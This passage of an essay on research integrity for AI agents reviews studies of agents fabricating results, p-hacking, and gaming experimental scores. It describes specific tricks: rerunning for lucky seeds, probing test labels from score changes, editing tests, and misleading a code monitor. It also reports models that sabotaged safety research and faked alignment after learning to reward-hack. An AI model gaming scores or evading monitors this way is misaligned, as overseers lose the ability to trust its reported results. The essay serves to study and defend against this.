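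Shah has described the findings more strongly in public. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that he told a research integrity conference that the systems had fabricated results and hidden all but the best of several runs. The behaviour is serious for anyone who relies on the papers, but the experiments do not show an intention to deceive. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said such systems already carry warnings that they need human oversight.

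These systems used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents did better in a broader test, though most of their papers still failed. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to recent work in computational and physical science, and scientists approve the grading criteria. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents each attempted 15 tasks, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity criteria. These include whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs and the described method matches the code. No paper passed all the criteria for integrity, completeness and scientific quality.

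According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), some papers described experiments that never took place. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity criteria on 11 of its 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so the 84% failure rate is not a rate of fabrication. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, which may have favored its own. The large differences between agents suggest that better models can avoid many of these faults, but nobody in this test rewarded the agents for positive results.

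### Searching for a significant result

A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Reporting only the significant results is called p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong if there were no effect. Running 20 analyses may take a person weeks, but an AI agent can do it in minutes.

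Language models also add new choices to an analysis. Social scientists often use them to label texts, as positive or negative in tone, for example, and then test a hypothesis on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that a researcher could make almost anything appear statistically significant by choosing the model and the wording of the prompt, even when using only the best models. The study shows how much room there is to search for a significant result, but because people made the choices, it doesn't show how often an AI agent would search by itself.

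Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan in advance, offers little protection here because anyone can secretly run a released model first and then register the analysis that worked. A psychologist can't do that with an experiment that hasn't happened. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. The researcher would have to wait for its release, and a result that depended on one model's quirks might well disappear.

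In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that analyse datasets on their own report p-values that are valid given the assumptions their data satisfy, and found that current agents do so unreliably. Choosing the wrong test is a different fault from searching for a favourable one, although both can produce false discoveries. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on artificial problems whose statistics a program could verify, and reliability improved substantially. The training rewarded correct analysis, so it gave the agent no incentive to favour significant results. This approach needs problems with known answers, which real research does not provide.

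### What complete records make possible

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find the four problems they had studied. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which ones did. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when given the code and the logs of every step.

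Even with complete records, this auditor would raise many false alarms. It caught 78% of the projects that had a problem but also flagged 30% of those that did not. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a given problem, it would flag 78 of them and 270 of the other 900, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The researchers also planted some of the problems by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

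Auditors have improved since then. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many known errors language models could find in policy research. On papers with one error each, the best model at the time caught around 30% in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. These figures aren't comparable with those from Luo and colleagues, and a detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. But they suggest that the weak results of 2025 were due to the auditor's limits as well as the difficulty of the task.

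Complete logs show readers how many attempts were behind a result, which they rarely know in human science. If a paper reports a p-value of 0.03 and the log shows 20 tests, a reader can apply a standard correction by dividing 0.05 by 20. The p-value is well above the corrected threshold for significance, 0.0025. Without the log, the result would look convincing. Drug trials are a partial exception, because regulators often know about trials that never appeared in a journal. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about two-thirds of the published ones would be.

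Logs also make it possible to check individual numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Records can also show differences between models that are not visible in the final answers. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, three leading models completed 84–89% of their research tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 made about 2.5 errors per task along the way, while GPT-5.4 made only 0.08.

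Somebody still has to read the records. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which experts judged two agent-written papers, the researchers spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes keeping a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI influenced. People could read that much faster than a full log, but if the agent writes it, the agent also decides which choices to leave out.

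## AI research agents that pursue an experimental score

Complete records help people check an agent's work afterward. Researchers can also design the experiment so that an agent gains less from cheating. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In both, groups of Claude agents spent days trying to raise a score and chose their own experiments. The agents in the first study had few restrictions and cheated in ways that surprised the researchers. The second study added safeguards, several of which have counterparts in human science.

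### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an experiment with nine agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using judgements that are often wrong. The researchers imitated this by training a language model on examples that a smaller model had labelled. In the main task, each example contained two chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which was better.

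The agents tried to raise a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The teacher is the small model, and the student is the larger model after it has learned from the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches if it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that stays at 60% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25.

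Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. With the teacher and ceiling accuracies from the example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents could propose any method, and they shared findings and code on a forum. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted patterns inside the larger model, and scored a PGR of 0.75. Another estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, used those estimates to correct its labels, and scored 0.78.

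The comparison with the two researchers is uneven, because they tuned published methods while the agents could also invent and combine methods. The agents could also submit unlimited sets of predictions, and a server returned their score on the test data each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test. Part of the 0.97 may therefore reflect luck or adaptation to that particular test.

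### From chat to mathematics, code and a commercial model

The researchers also tried two of the agents' best methods on other tasks, where the models judged whether mathematical answers or computer programs were correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the larger model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

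The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore did not test the method that scored 0.97.

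Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get useful information out of the commercial model. They asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test other ways of asking. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said in its headline that the results had "vanished in production", which is a little harsh for one attempt with one method. Still, a safety method has to work on models that people use, and this was the only trial on such a model.

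### How the agents gamed the first experiment

Some of the agents' tricks exploited patterns in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could score well by ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents worked out which language model had probably written each program, because some models were right more often than others. They also wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. These tricks can raise accuracy without showing how a strong model could learn from a weak one.

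Agents also used other tricks to exploit the scoring. They repeated the same training with different random settings, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. They also changed their predictions on the five test examples they were least sure about, one at a time, and worked out the correct labels from whether the score rose. On a test with 500 examples, five more correct answers raise accuracy by one percentage point, which adds 0.05 to the PGR if the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points.

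None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the experiment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but nobody can know how many tricks went unnoticed. The researchers had chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game than the other two.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit work for scoring suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. A limit of ten would also leave nine honest agents with barely one scored experiment each.

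Testing on somewhat different data did not reliably expose the tricks either. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside, which came from a different source or difficulty level but shared the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets, as they did when they tried methods from chat on mathematics and code.

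### Several benchmarks and a geometric mean

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study with agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obedience to instructions that an attacker hid in a document. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The score went onto a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

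The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The program then took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 63% to 50%, but its geometric mean is only ∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 43%, which is lower than the second method's 50%. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

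Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this safeguard. They had a team of agents reduce hidden-instruction attacks using a single benchmark, and the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the second result worse. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on the others.

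This is unusually direct evidence for a safeguard, because the researchers changed the score and observed the effect on the methods. Under geometric scoring, however, a method that works very well on two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third scores zero, the same as a useless method, so agents may abandon ideas that need only one more fix. In a sycophancy run that restricted the type of training, the best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but about 1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

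### A veto with a wide margin

A model could avoid helping criminals by refusing every request, but it would then be useless to everyone else. The researchers therefore rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, however well it scored on safety. They measured ability with 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. A method failed if, on any of these three measures, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

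With 200 questions, each confidence interval extends about six or seven points either way, so a model could lose more than ten points and still pass. The reported methods reduced the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say each fall was within its confidence interval. But if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. This calculation is rough because some of the ten models were the same, but the pattern still suggests the training did some harm. The researchers say the veto rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

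The veto mattered more in two week-long experiments with larger models, where agents worked on ten safety problems at once. Here the researchers also rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best permitted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 produced models that refused too much. Without this rule, the agents would have more than doubled their score by making the model less useful.

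### Hidden tests, frozen statements and code monitors

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden. The agents knew a hidden test existed but not which one, and the operating system prevented them from reading it. A hidden test can show whether a method generalizes only if it differs enough from the visible tests. For privacy and power seeking, the hidden questions came from the same benchmarks as some of the visible ones but concerned a different law or different games. For deception and sycophancy, the hidden questions came from other datasets.

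An agent also had to describe each method before trying it, including the reasoning, training data and settings. The system froze this statement and later published it with the result, so the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score. This resembles the first stage of a registered report, except that nobody reviewed the design for scientific merit. An agent could also still submit 150 statements and benefit from the luckiest result.

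Before training began, a Claude model read the agent's program and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a larger model. A second monitor checked that the program matched the frozen statement. If the agent then changed a line, the program needed approval again. These checks close a loophole in ordinary preregistration, where readers often can't tell whether the researchers followed their plan.

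The agents also submitted trained models instead of answers to test questions, so they could no longer find the correct label for a single question by changing their answer and watching the score.

### What the methods achieved

On the visible benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report. They also tested each failure on a second, larger model:

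| Failure | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Material in the hidden test | Size of larger model relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flawed rewards | 96% | Text-adventure games | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | Another deception dataset | 4.5 times |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 79% | Tasks that use software tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another kind of attack | 1.8 times |
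| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Questions on another law | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a visible benchmark | 4.7 times |
| Unsupported claims | 40% | Checks of summaries | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Longer conversations with false premises | 2 times |

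For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to the larger models. This is better evidence of transfer than the first study had, but even the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents difficult situations and another judges the tested model's responses. The methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks because nobody had used it to select these methods, while the researchers had used the benchmarks to choose among the leading ones.

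The Petri results also hint at how far the visible score remained useful. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower ratings safer. On hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5, and the winning method 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the higher leaderboard position brought no apparent benefit. This is consistent with the agents first finding real improvements and then fitting the benchmarks more closely. But the researchers compared only four methods on each of two failures, and may have missed small but real gains near the top.

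### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and for all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, and the people earned $150 an hour.

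The people could not run an experiment and revise their ideas. They had one attempt, and the agents had about 150, so the agents' best score also benefited more from lucky errors. The scoring rule probably put the people at a further disadvantage, since a first attempt that fails on just one benchmark scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the veto and scored above zero. A fairer comparison would give the people the same feedback, or compare their ideas with the first methods the agents proposed.

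In Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages every idea from six people. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. A version of the paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the human methods as "one-shot". Chen and colleagues don't treat the agent and human results as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

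The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the researchers compared the models on the same Petri audit the agent had been using to raise its score, and the early version had already received some safety training. The result shows that an agent can raise this score on a commercial-scale model with little time and data, but it doesn't show that a company could use one to replace the rest of its safety training.

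### How often the second study's agents cheated

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved programs. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories.

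Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became a method that the researchers reported. However, the 2.4% counts only cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, but that a model more intent on reward might.

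### Keeping parallel agents from choosing the same idea

Nine agents that all try the same method produce less than nine times the research of one agent. In the first study, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, they suggested that one agent look inside the larger model and that another give some training examples more weight. They gave a second team of nine agents no directions.

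The researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all agents use the same family. For nine agents, entropy is about 3.2 bits if each uses a different family, but only 0.5 bits if eight use one family and the ninth uses another. The team without directions quickly settled on a few families, while the other team stayed varied. The team without directions still reached almost three times the human baseline, but it was slower and finished well below 0.97. More detailed guidance did not help. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list concentrated on a few approaches, and many of the ideas failed in practice.

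The second study found much less benefit from different starting points. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one, and teams whose agents each had a different one, running each type seven times. Teams with different ideas started with more variety than teams with a shared idea (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams ended near 0.4 bits, and those without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

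The results may conflict because the second study's agents could abandon their starting idea after a fair trial and could see on the leaderboard which method was winning. The published literature on jailbreaks may also have offered a few obvious methods. The first study compared only one team of each type on its task, so some of the large difference it found could be due to chance. Together, the studies suggest that a starting direction can delay convergence but may not prevent it when agents can see and copy the leader.

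Proposed methods also converged strongly for some other failures. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from an earlier paper. In a separate experiment, the researchers accepted only ideas that another model rated as surprising. The winning methods became more novel and scored at least as well as before on the visible benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Requiring novelty therefore produced different methods, but the researchers still had to test which ones worked.

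### What a comparison of the studies cannot show

The second study's low rate of successful cheating does not prove that its safeguards worked. That study used a newer model on different tasks, and the first study did not report how often its agents cheated. Apart from the tests with a single benchmark, Chen and colleagues did not remove the main safeguards one at a time to see whether cheating increased, so the code monitor may have prevented a great deal of cheating or very little.

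Anthropic was also evaluating its own systems. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the programs, looked for cheating, and acted as questioner and judge in the Petri audits. If these models share a blind spot, an error can go undetected at every stage. Anthropic has published the code for both studies, so other groups can repeat the experiments with different models.

Both studies used scores to select methods but did not train the agents on those scores. A new copy of Claude would therefore not carry over any habit of cheating from the experiments. If a company trained agents on thousands of such scores, as Si and colleagues trained their model, the training would also reinforce any cheating that the monitors missed. Neither study shows how its safeguards would perform under such training.

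### Similar experiments and the case against measurable alignment

Other researchers have also seen coding agents exploit their scores. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's popular version of the loop, in which an agent keeps only the edits that raise its score. People who have run larger versions say its central weakness is that the score loses its link to the real goal. The paper also cites EvilGenie, a benchmark that gives agents the chance to write expected answers into their programs or edit the tests. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both did so openly in some cases, so the problem isn't limited to one company.

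Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote the instructions and tools around a model and selected new versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then counted cheating in 38 combinations of task and training setup not used for selection, all of which involved writing fast programs for processors. Later versions cheated less than earlier ones. The researchers had kept the score that the agents saw separate from the grade used to select them, which may have helped, but they could not identify which changes were responsible.

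The most detailed criticism comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check. A laboratory can measure whether a model lies on a benchmark, but it then has to judge what the result implies about how a more capable model would behave in situations too dangerous to test. If agents learn to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

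Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating related evidence as independent. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times, but if they share the same weakness, all three will miss it once in ten. The warning applies to the second study, where several of the checks used Claude.

They also report that cheating seems to increase as tasks get harder. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. The agents in the second study could usually make honest progress, so their 2.4% is a poor guide to what agents would do when stuck.

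Chen and colleagues reply that their own tasks are safer to automate because a method's success is measured by benchmarks. This answers part of the criticism, since an agent doesn't have to persuade a reviewer that its method lowered a measured rate of deception. But people still have to judge whether the benchmarks cover the deception they worry about, and they can't tell that from the agents' scores.

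Jan Leike, who helped write the first study, is more optimistic about measurement. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers can already measure progress in many parts of alignment, using PGR, automated audits and simulated attacks. For other parts, he suggests writing a list of criteria, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. Each revision depends on somebody noticing how the agents exploited the last version. In his study, none of the researchers had foreseen the tricks the agents used.

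## Which safeguards work for AI agents

Funders and journals designed their safeguards for people, who try a few ideas a year, remember how those ideas turned out and care what their colleagues think. AI agents share few of these traits. A safeguard that works for scientists will work for agents only if the agents, or the developers who run them, can meet the condition it depends on.

### How agents differ from scientists

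The most obvious difference is that AI agents try many more ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 exploits a flaw in a score. A laboratory that tries 20 ideas a year would exploit the flaw about once in 50 years. The model that Si and colleagues trained tried about 8,700 ideas in one experiment, so it would have exploited the flaw about nine times, and training would have reinforced the exploit each time.

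Agents that run on the same model are also nearly identical, so they tend to overlook the same things. Having one check another's work therefore adds less assurance than a check by a second laboratory, whose members have usually had different teachers and make different mistakes.

Fabricating data can end a scientist's career, but an agent has no career or reputation to lose. It faces no comparable loss unless its developer builds a penalty into the reward or withdraws the model. An agent also has one less reason to be cautious, because a failed run uses up only computing time. Developers can accidentally make agents cautious again, as Si and colleagues did when they scored every crashed program as zero.

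Finally, developers can record everything an agent does, rerun it from the same starting point and randomly assign rewards to copies of it. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether Australia's publication formula harmed its research, partly because they couldn't observe how the country would have done without the formula. A developer could train ten copies of a model with a given reward and ten without it, and compare them.

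### How cheating spreads from one task to others

Reward training can also spread a habit beyond the task where it was rewarded. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that these models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share their developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded any of this.

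The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disregard its developers' wishes elsewhere only when the cheating itself goes against those wishes.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with wrong test cases, so that honest solutions failed, and its instructions described some ways to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for a financial offence. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the runs in which the model learned to cheat. Models given the inoculating instruction scored about the same as models that had never learned to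 cheat.

Other research suggests that different kinds of gaming reinforce one another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason why misbehaviour spreads. They found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one narrow setting, but that general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances. Training therefore tends to produce the general version unless developers add a term that favours the narrow one.

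Cheating does not always spread to other behaviour. Attempts to reproduce the spread in open models have had inconsistent results, and some models have learned to cheat habitually without behaving noticeably worse in other ways. A replication by Golechha and colleagues, which Jose and Stastny discuss, also found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Nobody yet knows which models or training methods are most at risk, so for now a company that trains agents on experimental scores should also check their behaviour on tasks unrelated to those scores.

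Inoculation is also weak because it ties the behaviour to the training instruction instead of removing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it. Africa and Holmes report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also report that anyone who types a similar instruction can bring the behaviour back. In one of their tests, 32% of a model's answers were misaligned when a user typed the instruction. When they replaced the instruction with an artificial word that users cannot type, the figure fell to 0.1%. The replacement also worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. Anthropic adds that longer training sometimes weakens inoculation.

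### Trained values and professional norms

In the example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a researcher with a small bonus for writing papers still checked results because they cared about being right. Professional norms have a similar effect in real science. When self-citations began to help with promotion in Italy, many professors did not increase theirs.

Developers can try to train comparable values into a model. If this works, every copy has the same values, and developers can test them in thousands of invented situations, which no university could do with its job candidates. Values can also make other safeguards work better. For example, Anthropic's monitor could catch much of the cheating in its second agent study because the agents tended to mention the cheating in their reasoning.

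A value may pass every test and still not affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as news articles, that presented cheating as a way for developers to find flaws in their tasks. The model adopted this view, describing cheating favourably, keeping to its opinion under hostile questioning and rating its own cheating more kindly. If the belief had worked like an inoculating instruction, the model should then have learned to cheat without getting worse in other ways. Instead, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

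In a second experiment, similar documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but not override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and other bad conduct. Their evidence is indirect because they implanted tolerance of cheating rather than a norm against it, and they tested only one model. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a survey of a model's values can predict how it will respond to further training.

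Other people also hold scientists to their norms. A professor who stops caring about rigour still has to face referees, students and colleagues. Reward training changes the same weights that a model's values depend on, and no colleagues will notice if those values fade. Trained values may prevent some cheating that no monitor would catch, so they are worth having. But developers can't yet rely on them as universities rely on professional norms, and would have to test them again after each round of training.

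### Weighted counts, several measures and hidden tests

Norway gives triple points for articles in leading journals, but this could discourage routine work only if such an article took no more than three times the effort of an ordinary one. An agent that can write 50 ordinary articles in the time it needs for one leading-journal article would earn 50 points instead of 3. Developers could raise the weight, but would have to revise it for each faster model. Scoring each proposal separately, as Si and colleagues did, avoids the problem because the agent gains nothing from volume.

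Several measures are safer than one if an agent can't raise them all by the same trick. Italy's three promotion indicators offered little protection because two of them used citations. Anthropic's second study met this condition better, because methods that raised one benchmark did little for the others. Developers can test for this in advance, which a ministry can't easily do, by having some agents optimise a single measure and checking whether the others rise with it. If two measures rise together even when the research has not improved, they offer little more protection than one.

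A hidden test works if nobody can see it or prepare for it. Agents are easier to test this way than people in one respect, because a fresh copy of an agent remembers nothing from earlier tests, whereas people remember exam questions and pass them on. But agents can search the computers they work on and may find the tests or answers there. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks during one project, even though the developers had audited the tasks beforehand. Not all of the fixes concerned leaks, but one public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the program's version history. A hidden score also becomes less reliable if developers use it repeatedly to choose among agents, because they will eventually choose one that scored well by luck.

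### Advance registration, replication and expert panels

Registration restrains researchers only if they register before the results exist, so an agent working with an existing dataset or model can get round it by running the analysis first and registering the plan afterwards. Experiments in which AI agents are the subjects have the same problem. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers running them can stop collecting data when the results look good, switch outcomes or report selectively, as researchers did in experiments on people.

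Some evidence supports the proposal to register studies for a language model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested it on questions with known answers. In one task, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The true figure was presumably zero, because the reviews predate public chatbots, but some prompts and settings made models report a substantial share. In 73.9% of these cases, the false result disappeared when the researchers used the next model released. In the other task, models judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, and 72.7% of the false results disappeared.

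Luck explains part of the second figure. The researchers counted a result as false if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time, although the true rate was about 50%. On a sample of 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such results would disappear on a new attempt. Removing lucky results is one purpose of registration, but the figure doesn't show that models have very different biases. In a test that the researchers themselves had registered, six of seven false results disappeared. People wrote all the prompts, so we don't know how well the method would restrain an agent that earns rewards for significant results.

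Developers who control an agent's computer can add safeguards without waiting for a new model. They can lock the data until the agent has filed its plan, then check that its program follows the plan. Anthropic's second study did something similar with frozen statements and code monitors. Developers also need to count the plans, since an agent that files many will probably have one that succeeds by chance.

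Scientists who replicate a study bring different habits to it, and a failed replication can harm the original researchers' reputation. Repeating a study is much cheaper with AI agents, but another copy of the same model may repeat the original error, and an agent has no reputation to harm. Developers can compensate by using different models, new data and independently written code for replications, and by reducing an agent's reward when its results fail to replicate.

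How well this penalty works depends on how training uses the reward. In the earlier example of ten laboratories, if a laboratory loses all credit when a replication fails, the careless ones average 6 papers and the careful ones 8, but a careless one will usually still have the most papers. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever does well on average, so it would favour the careful methods. A search that keeps only the best result would usually favour a careless one. Training for the best attempt can help an agent make rare discoveries, but it would have the same weakness.

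Expert panels depend on people with enough time and knowledge to judge the work. The experts who rejected a Claude agent's two papers had both, but nobody could review every paper that closely. Developers can instead send experts a random sample. Suppose cheating adds 0.2 to an agent's score and experts check one paper in 20. Even if they recognise every case, the penalty must exceed 4 for cheating to lower the agent's average score, because 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Losing a career can be a penalty that large for a scientist. Developers can set a penalty of any size for an agent, but a large one also increases what the agent gains by getting past the experts.

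### Long horizons, random allocation and weaker incentives

HHMI gave long-term funding to scientists with strong records and ideas of their own, who could be expected to work well for years without close supervision. Developers can give agents a longer horizon in two ways. They can let each experiment run longer before scoring it, which helps methods that start slowly. They can also train the agent to maximise rewards over more steps, but then it can learn to take an early step that makes later cheating possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simple simulated world and found that agents cheated more as training took more future steps into account, although longer horizons also tended to improve performance.

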